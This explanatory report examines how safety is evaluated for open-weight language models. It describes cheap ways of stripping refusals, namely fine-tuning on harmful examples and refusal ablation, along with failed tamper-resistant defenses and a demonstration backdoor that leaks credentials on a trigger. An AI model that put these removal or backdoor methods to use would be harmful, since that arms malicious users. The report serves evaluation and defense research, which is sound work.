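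DeepSeek's strongest evidence about these models concerns their abilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the larger Pro and smaller Flash models in several reasoning modes and finds that the best configuration matches leading closed models on many reasoning tests. What the model can do for a malicious user is therefore a more pressing question than it was for DeepSeek's earlier models, but general reasoning scores provide only indirect evidence about it.

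### GLM, Qwen and the AI Safety Index

Z.AI and Alibaba make two of the most widely used open-weight model families, GLM and Qwen. Seven outside experts reviewed both companies and seven others for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The experts used model cards, papers, benchmark results and a company survey, with evidence up to June 3, 2026.

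Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, all known for releasing model weights, received the only F grades for risk assessment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, and Meta a D+.

Refusal rates don't directly affect those grades, which are based on six indicators: whether a company tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard it tries to draw them out, whether it runs trials to measure how much the model helps people, whether outsiders review its evaluations, whether outsiders test the model before release, and whether it pays people who find vulnerabilities. Standard safety benchmarks, including HELM Safety, fall under a separate category called current harms, in which Z.AI and Alibaba each received a C-. The panel praised Alibaba's benchmark results as stronger than expected. Both companies thus did tolerably in a category that includes tests of how a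 model answers, but failed on evidence about what their models could do if misused.

A company that got an F may still have run tests, because the panel could grade only what it could see. Z.AI answered the survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. The grades also apply to companies and their flagship models. Google DeepMind's C+ is based on its work on Gemini, so applying it to Gemma 4 would credit that model for tests of a different one.

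### The 500 most-downloaded models

The famous models account for a small part of downloads. Chae and colleagues found that nearly all of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had a model card, and about three-quarters had safety-specific fields. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, which lists what users may not do with a model.

A search of the models' documentation used keywords based on a list of generative AI risks from NIST, the US standards agency. It found at least one keyword about information security for 288 models, about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, and about harmful bias for 183.

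Probably fewer than half of all popular models come with a discussion of weapons of mass destruction. The study's keywords for that category include any word that begins with "capabilit", so a card that mentions a model's coding capabilities would count. The list for information security includes "capabilities" and "availability". Kimi K3 came out after the study, but its card would match the category for risks in how people relate to AI, because "interact" is a keyword and the card mentions "interactive visualizations".

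Keyword counts therefore show at most that a card mentions a topic. They can't distinguish a measured refusal rate from a warning that the model may produce harmful content. Chae and colleagues examined the content of safety sections and found that many consist of such warnings, without describing the tests, the failures or the conditions under which safety gets worse. They propose a template that would include these details.

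The study also compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation, which it used as a measure of depth. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts, so a firm can't assume that a model is well documented because it is popular. The developer mattered more. Meta's and Google's cards had many keywords, while Qwen's had few. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so the overall results partly reflect one company's habits.

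A high count from a keyword search deserves little trust. Gemma 4's card, for example, would match many safety keywords because it mentions dangerous content, hate speech, harassment, child abuse and bias, but it gives no safety figures.

### Changes since early 2025

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, surveyed what the main developers were publishing in March 2025. They wanted every company to report results for both a model that refuses nothing (pre-mitigation) and the model with its safeguards (post-mitigation). They praised OpenAI for reporting both for o1, a closed model, but found much less reporting for open-weight models.

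Meta tested Llama 3.1 for chemical, biological and similar risks, but its public account of the result was one sentence saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Bowen and colleagues could not tell whether this described a model with or without its refusals. Meta also published cybersecurity tests of models "without guardrails", but those models still refused some requests. Gemma 4's phrase "without safety filters" can be misread in the same way.

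Alibaba's documentation for Qwen-2 included a short safety evaluation, in which the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy violations. The documentation for DeepSeek-V3 had no safety evaluation. The table compares these three models with newer releases.

| Model | Version in the safety tests | Prompts | Safety figures | Tests without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
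| Llama 3.1 (2024) | Unclear for weapons risks | Weapons and cybersecurity | One sentence on weapons risks | Attempted for cybersecurity, but the models still refused |
| Qwen-2 (2024) | With trained refusals | Four topics | Low compliance rates | None |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | No tests | No tests | None | None |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Default model | Two in-house sets | Scores by category | A retrained copy, for biology and cybersecurity |
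| Gemma 4 (2026) | With trained refusals, without filters | Unnamed | None | None |
| Kimi K3 (2026), card only | No tests | No tests | None | None |

Safety reporting has not improved steadily over time. Gemma 4's documents came out almost a year after the gpt-oss card and contain far less about safety. Practice also varies within a single company. *Kimi K3* included no safety results, but three months later Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot used a launch post, where few people would look for a safety evaluation, to describe how it had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits.

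DeepSeek changed course as well, at least for one model. The peer-reviewed paper on DeepSeek-R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, had a safety report in its supplementary material, with results from public and in-house benchmarks, tests in several languages, and jailbreaks. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and higher when the company's separate risk-control system was running. DeepSeek also warned that further fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections. Readers can compare the results with and without the risk-control system to see how much it contributes, which they can't do with Google DeepMind's documents for Gemma 4. The model still had its trained refusals in both sets of results.

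## How removing safeguards changes refusal and capability

DeepSeek had good reason to warn that further fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections. Removing a model's refusals takes few resources and usually works, and the model keeps nearly all of its knowledge.

### What removal costs

Researchers often measure the effort needed to remove safeguards by the number of training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Casper and colleagues write that even against a model that resists thousands of steps, an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most models' safeguards fail after far fewer steps. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reviews several earlier attempts. In one, researchers used fine-tuning to cut the rate at which Llama 2 and Mixtral chat models refused unsafe instructions from 100%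 to about 1%. Another team needed only 340 examples to remove GPT-4's safeguards.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a July 2025 study from the research organisation FAR.AI, removed safeguards by training models on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Training took between 4 and 24 steps, depending on the model. Even the largest, with 405 billion parameters, needed only one server with eight graphics processors. The study's second method, refusal ablation, involves no training. It identifies a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it.

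Many users would not have to remove safeguards themselves. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

The FAR.AI team ran the same tests on each model before and after its safeguards were removed. They tested six of Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion. All eleven were post-trained chat versions.

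The team measured compliance with new questions about mass-casualty weapons and serious cyberattacks, since older sets such as AdvBench mostly concern ordinary crime. They had a language model write the questions and discarded any that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled safe. That left 283 questions on biology, 312 on chemistry and 516 on cyberattacks. The set is imperfect, as one of the published examples asks for an antidote to strychnine, though in a way meant to hide the poisoning. The judge model from StrongREJECT classified each answer as complying or refusing.

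To measure knowledge, the team used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on the same three subjects. It tests knowledge related to dangerous tasks because nobody can safely publish a test of the tasks themselves. The questions are mostly harmless on their own, so models rarely refuse them. As a further precaution against refusals, the team counted whichever of A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so they got an answer even when the model would have refused to write one.

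According to the study's summary, the Llama models' compliance rose from typically under 5% to as much as 95%, while accuracy barely changed. The detailed results are more varied. As released, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models complied with 18% and 39% of the biology questions, and the Qwen models with 20% to 75%. After refusal ablation, several of the larger models complied with 98% or more.

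Accuracy on the biology questions was much steadier. Fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples never changed a Llama model's score by more than one percentage point. The largest change in either family was the smallest Qwen model's drop from 51% to 45%. If safety training had removed the models' knowledge of biology, undoing the refusals should have changed their scores. The results fit the "wrapper" account of fine-tuning from Jain and colleagues.

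### Effective dangerous capability and the safety gap

A model that knows a great deal but refuses every dangerous request gives a malicious user nothing, and so does a model that agrees to everything and knows nothing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* therefore multiplies the two measurements to estimate effective dangerous capability, E, which is how far a model will and can give accurate help with a dangerous request:

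E = compliance rate × accuracy

The safety gap is the difference that removal makes:

safety gap = E without safeguards − E with safeguards

In an example using the study's rounded figures, a small model has an accuracy of 0.55 and a large one has 0.85, and each complies with 5% of dangerous requests as released and 95% after its safeguards are removed.

- For the small model, E is 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.03 with safeguards and 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 without them, a gap of about 0.50.
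- For the large model, E is 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.04 with safeguards and 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 without them, a gap of about 0.77.

The large model knows far more, but with safeguards on, its E is only 0.015 higher, which is less than the sampling error for 283 biology questions. Without safeguards, the difference between the two models is 0.285, or 19 times as large. E rises by only a twentieth of any gain in knowledge at 5% compliance, but by nearly all of it at 95%. Scores taken with safeguards can therefore stay flat from one model size to the next while the gap between them and scores taken without safeguards widens.

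The table shows the measured biology results of fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples. The last three columns are derived from the study's compliance and accuracy figures.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | E before | E after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.57, 0.57 | 0.02, 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.03, 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
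| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.83, 0.82 | 0.39, 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.82, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 0.85, 0.85 | 0.03, 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.51, 0.45 | 0.74, 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.75, 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.43, 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
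| Qwen-2.5 32B | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.21, 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The gap roughly doubles from the smallest Llama model to the largest, from 0.32 to 0.65. Both figures are somewhat below the 0.50 and 0.77 in the rounded example because this kind of fine-tuning did not get the models to 95% compliance.

FAR.AI explains the flat scores by saying that refusal improves with scale, just as knowledge does. That describes the Qwen models well. Their compliance as released falls from about 75% in the two smallest to about 20% in the two largest, so E with safeguards goes down as the models get more knowledgeable. As released, the 72-billion-parameter model appears much safer than the 1.5-billion one (0.18 against 0.50), but it is the more dangerous of the two once refusals are removed (0.77 against 0.53). Llama's refusals do not improve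 steadily with size. For most of that family, compliance is so close to zero that multiplying by it hides any difference in knowledge, which is enough to explain the flat scores.

The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models know more than the 8-billion one and have a higher E both before and after removal, but their gaps are smaller because they refused less to begin with. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of biology requests that models should refuse, reports a best score for open-weight models of 47.1%, for gpt-oss-120b, and a lowest of 5.6%, for DeepSeek-V3.1. A model that already answers about 94% of dangerous requests can have a gap of at most 0.06, however much biology it knows. E without safeguards better indicates what a malicious user could get, and the gap measures how much the released model's behavior understates it.

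Tse and colleagues cite the widening gap as a reason for developers to estimate it before choosing a model's size. The trend is based on only two model families, both from 2024, and FAR.AI says it would need to test more before treating the pattern as general.

### How far the formula can be trusted

WMDP questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing gets about 25% by guessing. If it also complied with every request, the formula would give it an E of 0.25. A standard correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks at random:

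corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

An accuracy of 0.55 becomes 0.40, and 0.85 becomes 0.80. With the same compliance rates as before, the gaps shrink from 0.50 and 0.77 to 0.36 and 0.72. The large model's gap is now twice the small model's, up from about one and a half times. So the original formula overstates small models' knowledge and understates how quickly the gap grows with model size.

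Multiplying the two rates also assumes they are independent, meaning that a model is as likely to know the answer to a request it accepts as to one it refuses. If both rates described the same set of questions, the share that a model both answers and gets right could be anything from compliance + accuracy − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) up to the smaller of the two rates. With 95% compliance and 0.85 accuracy, that range is 0.80 to 0.85, so the product of 0.81 can't be far off. For Llama-3.1 70B as released, with 39% compliance and 0.83 accuracy, the range is 0.22 to 0.39. The assumption matters most for models that refuse some requests and answer many others. Safety training probably targets the most dangerous topics. If so, the requests a model accepts are milder than average, and E with safeguards is too high.

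A more serious weakness is that the two rates come from different questions. One WMDP question asks what phase mustard gas is in at room temperature, and knowing the answer hardly helps someone make it. Picking the right option from a list is also easier than writing correct instructions, and an attacker in a laboratory must deal with equipment, materials and failed attempts that no multiple-choice test covers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* acknowledges that E will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at WMDP's harmless ones. A better test would pair realistic dangerous requests with experts' answers, but the team knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could be a security risk.

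E could also be too low. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes its datasets as deliberately small and says they may not fully reveal what a model can do. The result also depends on the removal method. With refusal ablation instead of fine-tuning, the gap for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model is 0.73, higher than the 0.65 for the fine-tuned model fifty times its size. The FAR.AI team could not produce a good ablated version of the largest model, so the two can't be compared with ablation applied to both. A published gap is best read as what one team achieved with the methods it tried.

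After ablation, large models' compliance is so close to 100% that E is practically equal to the WMDP score. The formula then adds nothing to that knowledge test, and its usefulness depends entirely on how good the test is.

### Loss of answer quality

Some methods of removing safeguards damage the model in ways that multiple-choice accuracy does not detect. The FAR.AI team gave each model 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku rate the answers. Fine-tuning typically lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's rating dropped from 0.93 to 0.70 after training on the harmful examples, even though its WMDP biology score stayed at 0.73. E does not reflect this damage, so the damaged model still counts as fully capable.

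Larger models lost less performance. The 405-billion-parameter model's rating fell from 0.97 to 0.92, a difference that could be partly chance with only 100 questions. Refusal ablation barely reduced performance at any size. The 8-billion-parameter model kept a rating of 0.92 after ablation and complied with 98% of the biology questions. Removing a model's refusals therefore does not reliably make it less capable.

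*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a much larger set of experiments. It attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, searching through many training settings for each. The StrongREJECT judge scored the harmfulness of the results from 0 to 1. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard general exam. Within that limit, at least one attack pushed every model's average harmfulness above 0.74.

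When the team dropped the limit and looked only for the highest harmfulness score, some models were badly damaged. Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state may agree to anything, but its answers might be of little use to an attacker. A before-and-after comparison that reports only compliance could make it look very dangerous.

Preliminary tests on two larger models gave no sign that larger models better resist the removal of safeguards. Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, each higher than the score of the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family under the same kind of attack.

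### Accidental loss through ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals by accident. The FAR.AI team also fine-tuned its models on answers that a safety dataset had marked as safe, many of which were polite refusals of harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model's compliance on the biology questions rose from 0% to 74% after training on 50 of these answers, and reached 86% after 1,000. The toolkit searches automatically for training settings, so an ordinary user might see a smaller effect, but nothing in the examples looks like an attack.

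Fine-tuning of the kind that businesses and hospitals do has produced similar results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the same Llama model on either medical exam questions or general instructions substantially weakened its refusals.

Fraser and colleagues studied how reliably such damage can be measured. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, each on two popular sets of general questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing anything related to safety. Each set had 14,624 examples. They trained for five passes through the data and repeated every run five times, changing only the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. They then recorded the share of SORRY-Bench's 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled.

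Compliance rose substantially in every case, but the amount varied unpredictably with the random seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of requests, a difference of about 40 requests between models trained on the same data with the same settings. A researcher who trained one model with a new safety method and one without it could easily see a nine-point improvement due entirely to chance.

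Scores also varied when the team tested the same fine-tuned model repeatedly with some randomness in its answers, generally more than the original model's did. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model rebuked the user on one try and wrote a xenophobic tirade on another. Fraser and colleagues recommend several training runs and repeated tests, despite the cost.

The size of the increase is hard to interpret because the paper describes both models as instruction-tuned but links to the versions with only pretraining. If the team used those versions, the models had few trained refusals to lose, and part of the increase may come from learning to answer questions at all. The FAR.AI and *RefusalGuard* results don't have this problem, since both come from chat versions.

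The choice of training examples seems to matter a great deal. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, compliance rose far less than when it was trained on the human-written answers. Most of the increase with the human-written answers therefore came from their unfamiliar content, not from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) suggests a more specific explanation, that fine-tuning makes a model less safe when each example trains it to answer where it would have refused. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples barely changed the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's harm score, which went from 1.01 to 1.00. The researchers then reworded the same 100 questions to make the model more likely to refuse them, but kept the original harmless answers. Before training, the model refused 88% of the questions in the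 most provocative rewording. Fine-tuning on reworded questions like these made the model less safe. If the explanation is right, a company that fine-tunes a model to stop over-refusing runs a particular risk of weakening the refusals it wants to keep.

Users who notice the damage may be able to undo it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the internal direction associated with refusal from the original model back into the fine-tuned one, in effect reversing refusal ablation. This helps only honest developers, since a malicious one would have no reason to apply the repair.

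### Tamper-resistant training

Researchers have tried for several years to train refusals that survive later fine-tuning, but as of 2026 no published method withstands a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues note that developers of these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other teams attack the defenses, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

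Hossain and colleagues found the same in their own tests. Their 21 models included five versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had hardened against attack, and the safeguards failed in all five. The most resistant, trained with a method called TAR, had a worst-case harmfulness score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored only 0.18 on the general exam, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model, so few people would choose to use it.

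Defenses did better when the team weakened the attack to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, a method called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after this weaker attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but it was largely ineffective against the full attack. This suggests that such defenses could help against careless fine-tuning, even if they do little to stop someone deliberately trying to remove a model's safeguards.

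Unlearning, which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge it has already learned, has not proved much more durable. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that reversed it with fewer than 100 examples. Tse and colleagues consider filtering the pretraining data one of the most durable defenses available. But Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers.

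## What a refusal rate shows, and to whom

The main critics of refusal rates for open-weight models still see some value in them, even though retraining can remove a model's refusals for tens of dollars and no published defense reliably prevents it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by researchers at OpenAI, grants that refusal tests give "useful signal" but describes "one key flaw", which is that they study only the released version of a model. Its examples are the reports for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, whose developers used refusals to estimate possible harm. Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI argue that testing a model only with safeguards on, or only with them off, can give a misleading picture of its safety.

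### The argument against refusal rates

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. A refusal rate describes the model with the weights its developer published.
2. Anyone who has those weights can cheaply make a version that refuses almost nothing.
3. That version keeps nearly all of the original's knowledge and skill.
4. Some people who want to cause serious harm will make such a version, or get one from somebody else.

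If all four are true, what those people can do with the model depends on its capabilities, and its published refusal rate is little help in estimating the danger.

A refusal rate describes the published weights by definition. The experiments on safeguard removal support the claims about cost and capability, and OpenAI has added more evidence. Its researchers gave gpt-oss another round of reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its performance on tests such as GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Some attacks badly damage a model, but an attacker who notices the damage can try another method. Most of the disagreement is about the premise that is hardest to test, which concerns what people will do.

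A reader could easily mistake refusal for inability on Gryphon Free Response, one of OpenAI's biology tests. The test requires long written answers, and the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to give them. A copy that OpenAI trained to be as capable as possible in biology beat the human experts' score. Some of the copy's improvement across OpenAI's biology tests came from new skill, not only from refusing less. But three other open-weight models scored about as well on Gryphon without such training, after researchers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get past their refusals. A score of zero was therefore a very poor guide to what a model of this kind knows. On the other biology tests, the questions looked harmless enough that gpt-oss rarely refused, so its refusals hid much less of its ability.

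A refusal rate could be indirect evidence of other safeguards, since a developer who trains refusals carefully may also take precautions that are harder to undo, such as keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data. But this kind of filtering seems to have made little difference for gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut back the biology data for that model but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. When the researchers trained away both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. Other developers may filter more effectively, but readers can't tell from a refusal rate whether they have.

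### How much a refusal rate should change an estimate of danger

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 open-weight models are dangerous, meaning that a competent person who has the weights could use them to cause serious harm. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these models should put the chance that it is dangerous at 30%.

Suppose also that 95% of the dangerous models refuse harmful requests well, and so do 90% of the safe ones. Testers then give every model a capability test without safeguards. Only 10% of the dangerous models get a low score, compared with 80% of the safe ones. The reader's new estimate after seeing a result comes from Bayes' rule:

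chance of danger = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the original estimate, a is the share of dangerous models that get the result, and b is the share of safe models that get it.

| Result | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses well | 285 | 630 | 31% |
| Refuses badly | 15 | 70 | 18% |
| Low capability score without safeguards | 30 | 560 | 5% |
| High capability score without safeguards | 270 | 140 | 66% |

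Learning that a model refuses well raises the estimate from 30% to 31%, which hardly justifies running the test. A low capability score lowers it from 30% to 5%. The size of the change depends on the ratio of a to b, and the change is small when dangerous and safe models get a result almost equally often. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, for good refusals and 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 0.125, for a low capability score.

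Oddly, under these figures, a model that refuses badly is less likely to be dangerous. This could happen in practice, since the least knowledgeable models in FAR.AI's tests of Qwen-2.5 were also the worst at refusing. The pattern may not hold in general, but if only 70% of dangerous models refused well, a good refusal rate would still lower the estimate only slightly, to 25%.

The capability test's advantage also depends on how well the testers do their work. If they made little effort and 40% of dangerous models scored low, a low score would lower the estimate only to about 18%.

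The calculation gives a very different result for a school that wants to know whether a model, run exactly as published, is likely to give its pupils harmful answers. Assume again that 30% of models have the problem, but that 10% of those models refuse well on a suitable test, compared with 90% of the others. These figures are also invented, but a large difference is plausible because the test measures nearly the same behavior that the school cares about. A good refusal rate would then lower the estimated chance of a problem from 30% to about 5%, making it as informative for the school as the capability test was for someone worried about misuse of the weights.

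### Four combinations of capability and refusal

Bowen and colleagues combine the two kinds of test into four cases, based on whether a model has dangerous capabilities without safeguards and whether it reliably refuses dangerous requests with them. The table shows what each case implies for a company that might serve the model on its own computers or release the weights.

| Dangerous capabilities | Refusals | Serving the model | Releasing the weights |
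|---|---|---|---|
| None found | Strong | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| None found | Weak | May be safe | May be safe |
| Found | Strong | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Found | Weak | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

Bowen and colleagues discuss deploying a harmless model with weak refusals, but they do not separately discuss releasing its weights. Their reasoning also applies to weights, since removing the refusals would expose nothing dangerous. They warn that the company needs better safeguards before it deploys a more capable model.

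When a dangerous model has strong refusals, the way the company provides access matters most. The company could offer the model through a restricted service if it protects the weights from theft. It should not let customers fine-tune the model until it has highly reliable safeguards for fine-tuning, and it should not release the weights at all. A refusal rate of 99% supports offering the restricted service but does not affect the decision about releasing the weights.

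Some developers would find the verdict on releasing dangerous models too strict. When OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss, it gave considerable weight to how much the model would add to what people could already get elsewhere. Even that approach compares models' capabilities, not their refusal rates.

To show how the scheme works, Bowen and colleagues applied it to four closed models of the time. They measured knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions from WMDP. To measure compliance, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labeled unsafe. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a shorter account of the work, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) set the limits at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance and stressed that both were arbitrary.

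OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% of the chemistry questions right, so both counted as dangerous. o1 complied with no more than 15% of the dangerous requests, so under the scheme it could be served with restrictions. GPT-4o complied with half of them, so it needed stronger safeguards first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55% and 45% on knowledge and rarely complied, so both might have been safe even with their weights released.

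That last conclusion is a lot to draw from one chemistry test, which doesn't cover biology, cyberattacks or other risks. The compliance figures are also imprecise. If a model complied with 6 of 39 requests, or 15%, the 95% confidence interval would be about 7% to 30%, which includes the 20% limit. Raising the accuracy limit from 60% to 80% would also change the classification, so that all four models count as lacking dangerous capabilities. The scheme organizes results, but someone still has to decide where to set the capability limit.

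Bowen and colleagues also defend doing both tests, because tests should help people plan as well as show that a model is safe. Refusal results for a weak model, for example, can show whether a company's training methods are ready for a stronger one. One test could be enough if the only goal were a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that engineers often use to justify a system as safe to operate in a particular setting. A developer could make a convincing case by showing either that a model lacks dangerous capabilities or that its safeguards reliably keep it from helping with harm.

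For an open-weight release, the objection strengthens the critics' argument. A safety case based on reliable refusals assumes that the refusals stay in place, which the developer can't guarantee once the model is downloaded. That leaves only the case based on missing capabilities. The developer of a harmless open-weight model could skip the refusal test and still have a sound safety case against misuse, but it would be withholding information that many users want.

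### Readers who use the published weights

A refusal rate is useful to people whose risks come from someone who can send the model messages but does not control its weights. That includes most people who will ever use an open-weight model.

Some people install a small model on a laptop to help with letters and homework, and have no wish to retrain it. They want to know whether it will give dangerous advice to a teenager who asks for it in a bad moment, and whether it will refuse ordinary questions that contain an alarming word. Refusal and over-refusal rates measure both fairly directly, provided the tests used the user's language and settings. The user should also check that the file is the one the developer tested, because people often run compressed copies to save memory, and compression can weaken refusals without a visible loss of ability.

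The warning about compression comes from joint guidance that NVIDIA and Microsoft published in October 2026 for companies that run open-weight models. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) presents the guidance for Microsoft as a shared set of risk categories, evaluations and controls. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the guidance lists 30 types of risk under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. The guidance describes safeguards run by a model's provider as "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights. It recommends that the company deploying the model supply its own controls and gather its own evidence about how the model behaves in the intended use.

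The company may also have legal reasons to do so. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's briefing for businesses, explains that a company running a model on its own systems becomes responsible for monitoring its use and for safeguards against inappropriate content. It is sensible for the company to use published refusal rates to shortlist models. It should then repeat the test with its own system prompt, and again after any fine-tuning.

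NVIDIA and Microsoft advise firms to "establish provenance before behavior". This means checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. If somebody altered the file, the developer's scores describe a different model. New behavioral tests may not reveal the change either. Markovic describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a small open model, causing it to reveal a software project's credentials in response to a particular trigger. A refusal test without the trigger would be very unlikely to expose the backdoor.

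#### Scale AI's work on Nemotron

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives a good example of a customer who needs refusals. An analyst at a defense agency uses an open-weight model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst makes a routine request for a summary of public reporting on a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one, presenting the request as a training exercise. No provider filters these requests or the model's answers, so the model's trained refusals may be the only safeguard. They can work because the analyst presumably can't replace the weights, although whoever administers the network could.

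Scale AI, the company behind the FORTRESS benchmark, trained two of NVIDIA's open Nemotron models to handle such cases better. It tested each model on pairs of similar requests, one it should refuse and one it should answer. FORTRESS gives a risk score for the dangerous prompts and an over-refusal score for their harmless lookalikes, and lower is better for both. Training cut Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's risk score from 25.8 to 15.3 with step-by-step reasoning turned on.

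The first stage of training lowered the risk score to 20.8 without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The later stages lowered it further, but over-refusal rose from 8.0% to 12.5%, or about 22 more of the 500 harmless prompts. A bakery's chatbot would seldom receive such prompts, but the defense analyst might write them often and could reasonably prefer the model from the first stage.

The reasoning setting affected the risk score even more than training did. With reasoning turned off, the score was 56.4 before training and 38.1 afterward. The trained model without reasoning was riskier than the untrained model with it. For a firm that turns reasoning off to save money, the relevant score is 38.1, not the 15.3 measured with reasoning on.

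Scale AI's other refusal test covers profiling, which is sorting or ranking people by traits the model has guessed, such as religion or national origin. A manager might ask for job candidates ranked by interview score, which is fine, and then ask which are probably foreign-born. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined 8% of 260 profiling requests before training and 59% afterward. It completed 99.8% of the lawful versions both times. It declined 54% in tenant screening and enforcement, two areas the training had not covered.

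A refusal rate is a very suitable measure of this danger because the person asking is probably an employee in a hurry, not someone prepared to retrain a model, and the employer could be liable for the result. The test also shows the employer that the improved model still complies with about four in ten profiling requests, so the employer needs other controls.

Scale AI sells this kind of training and built FORTRESS, the profiling test, and some of the training data, so an outside test of the same models would be more convincing. Still, the work shows how developers can use refusal scores to improve models and to find the drawbacks of those improvements. Refusals are cheap to add as well as to remove. The profiling training took 27 processor-hours and cost about $186.

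#### Companies that host a model for others

Many companies host open-weight models on their own computers and sell access to the models. Customers cannot change the weights, so trained refusals and the host's other safeguards work much as they do in a closed service. A refusal rate therefore gives the host some information about how the model will respond even to malicious customers.

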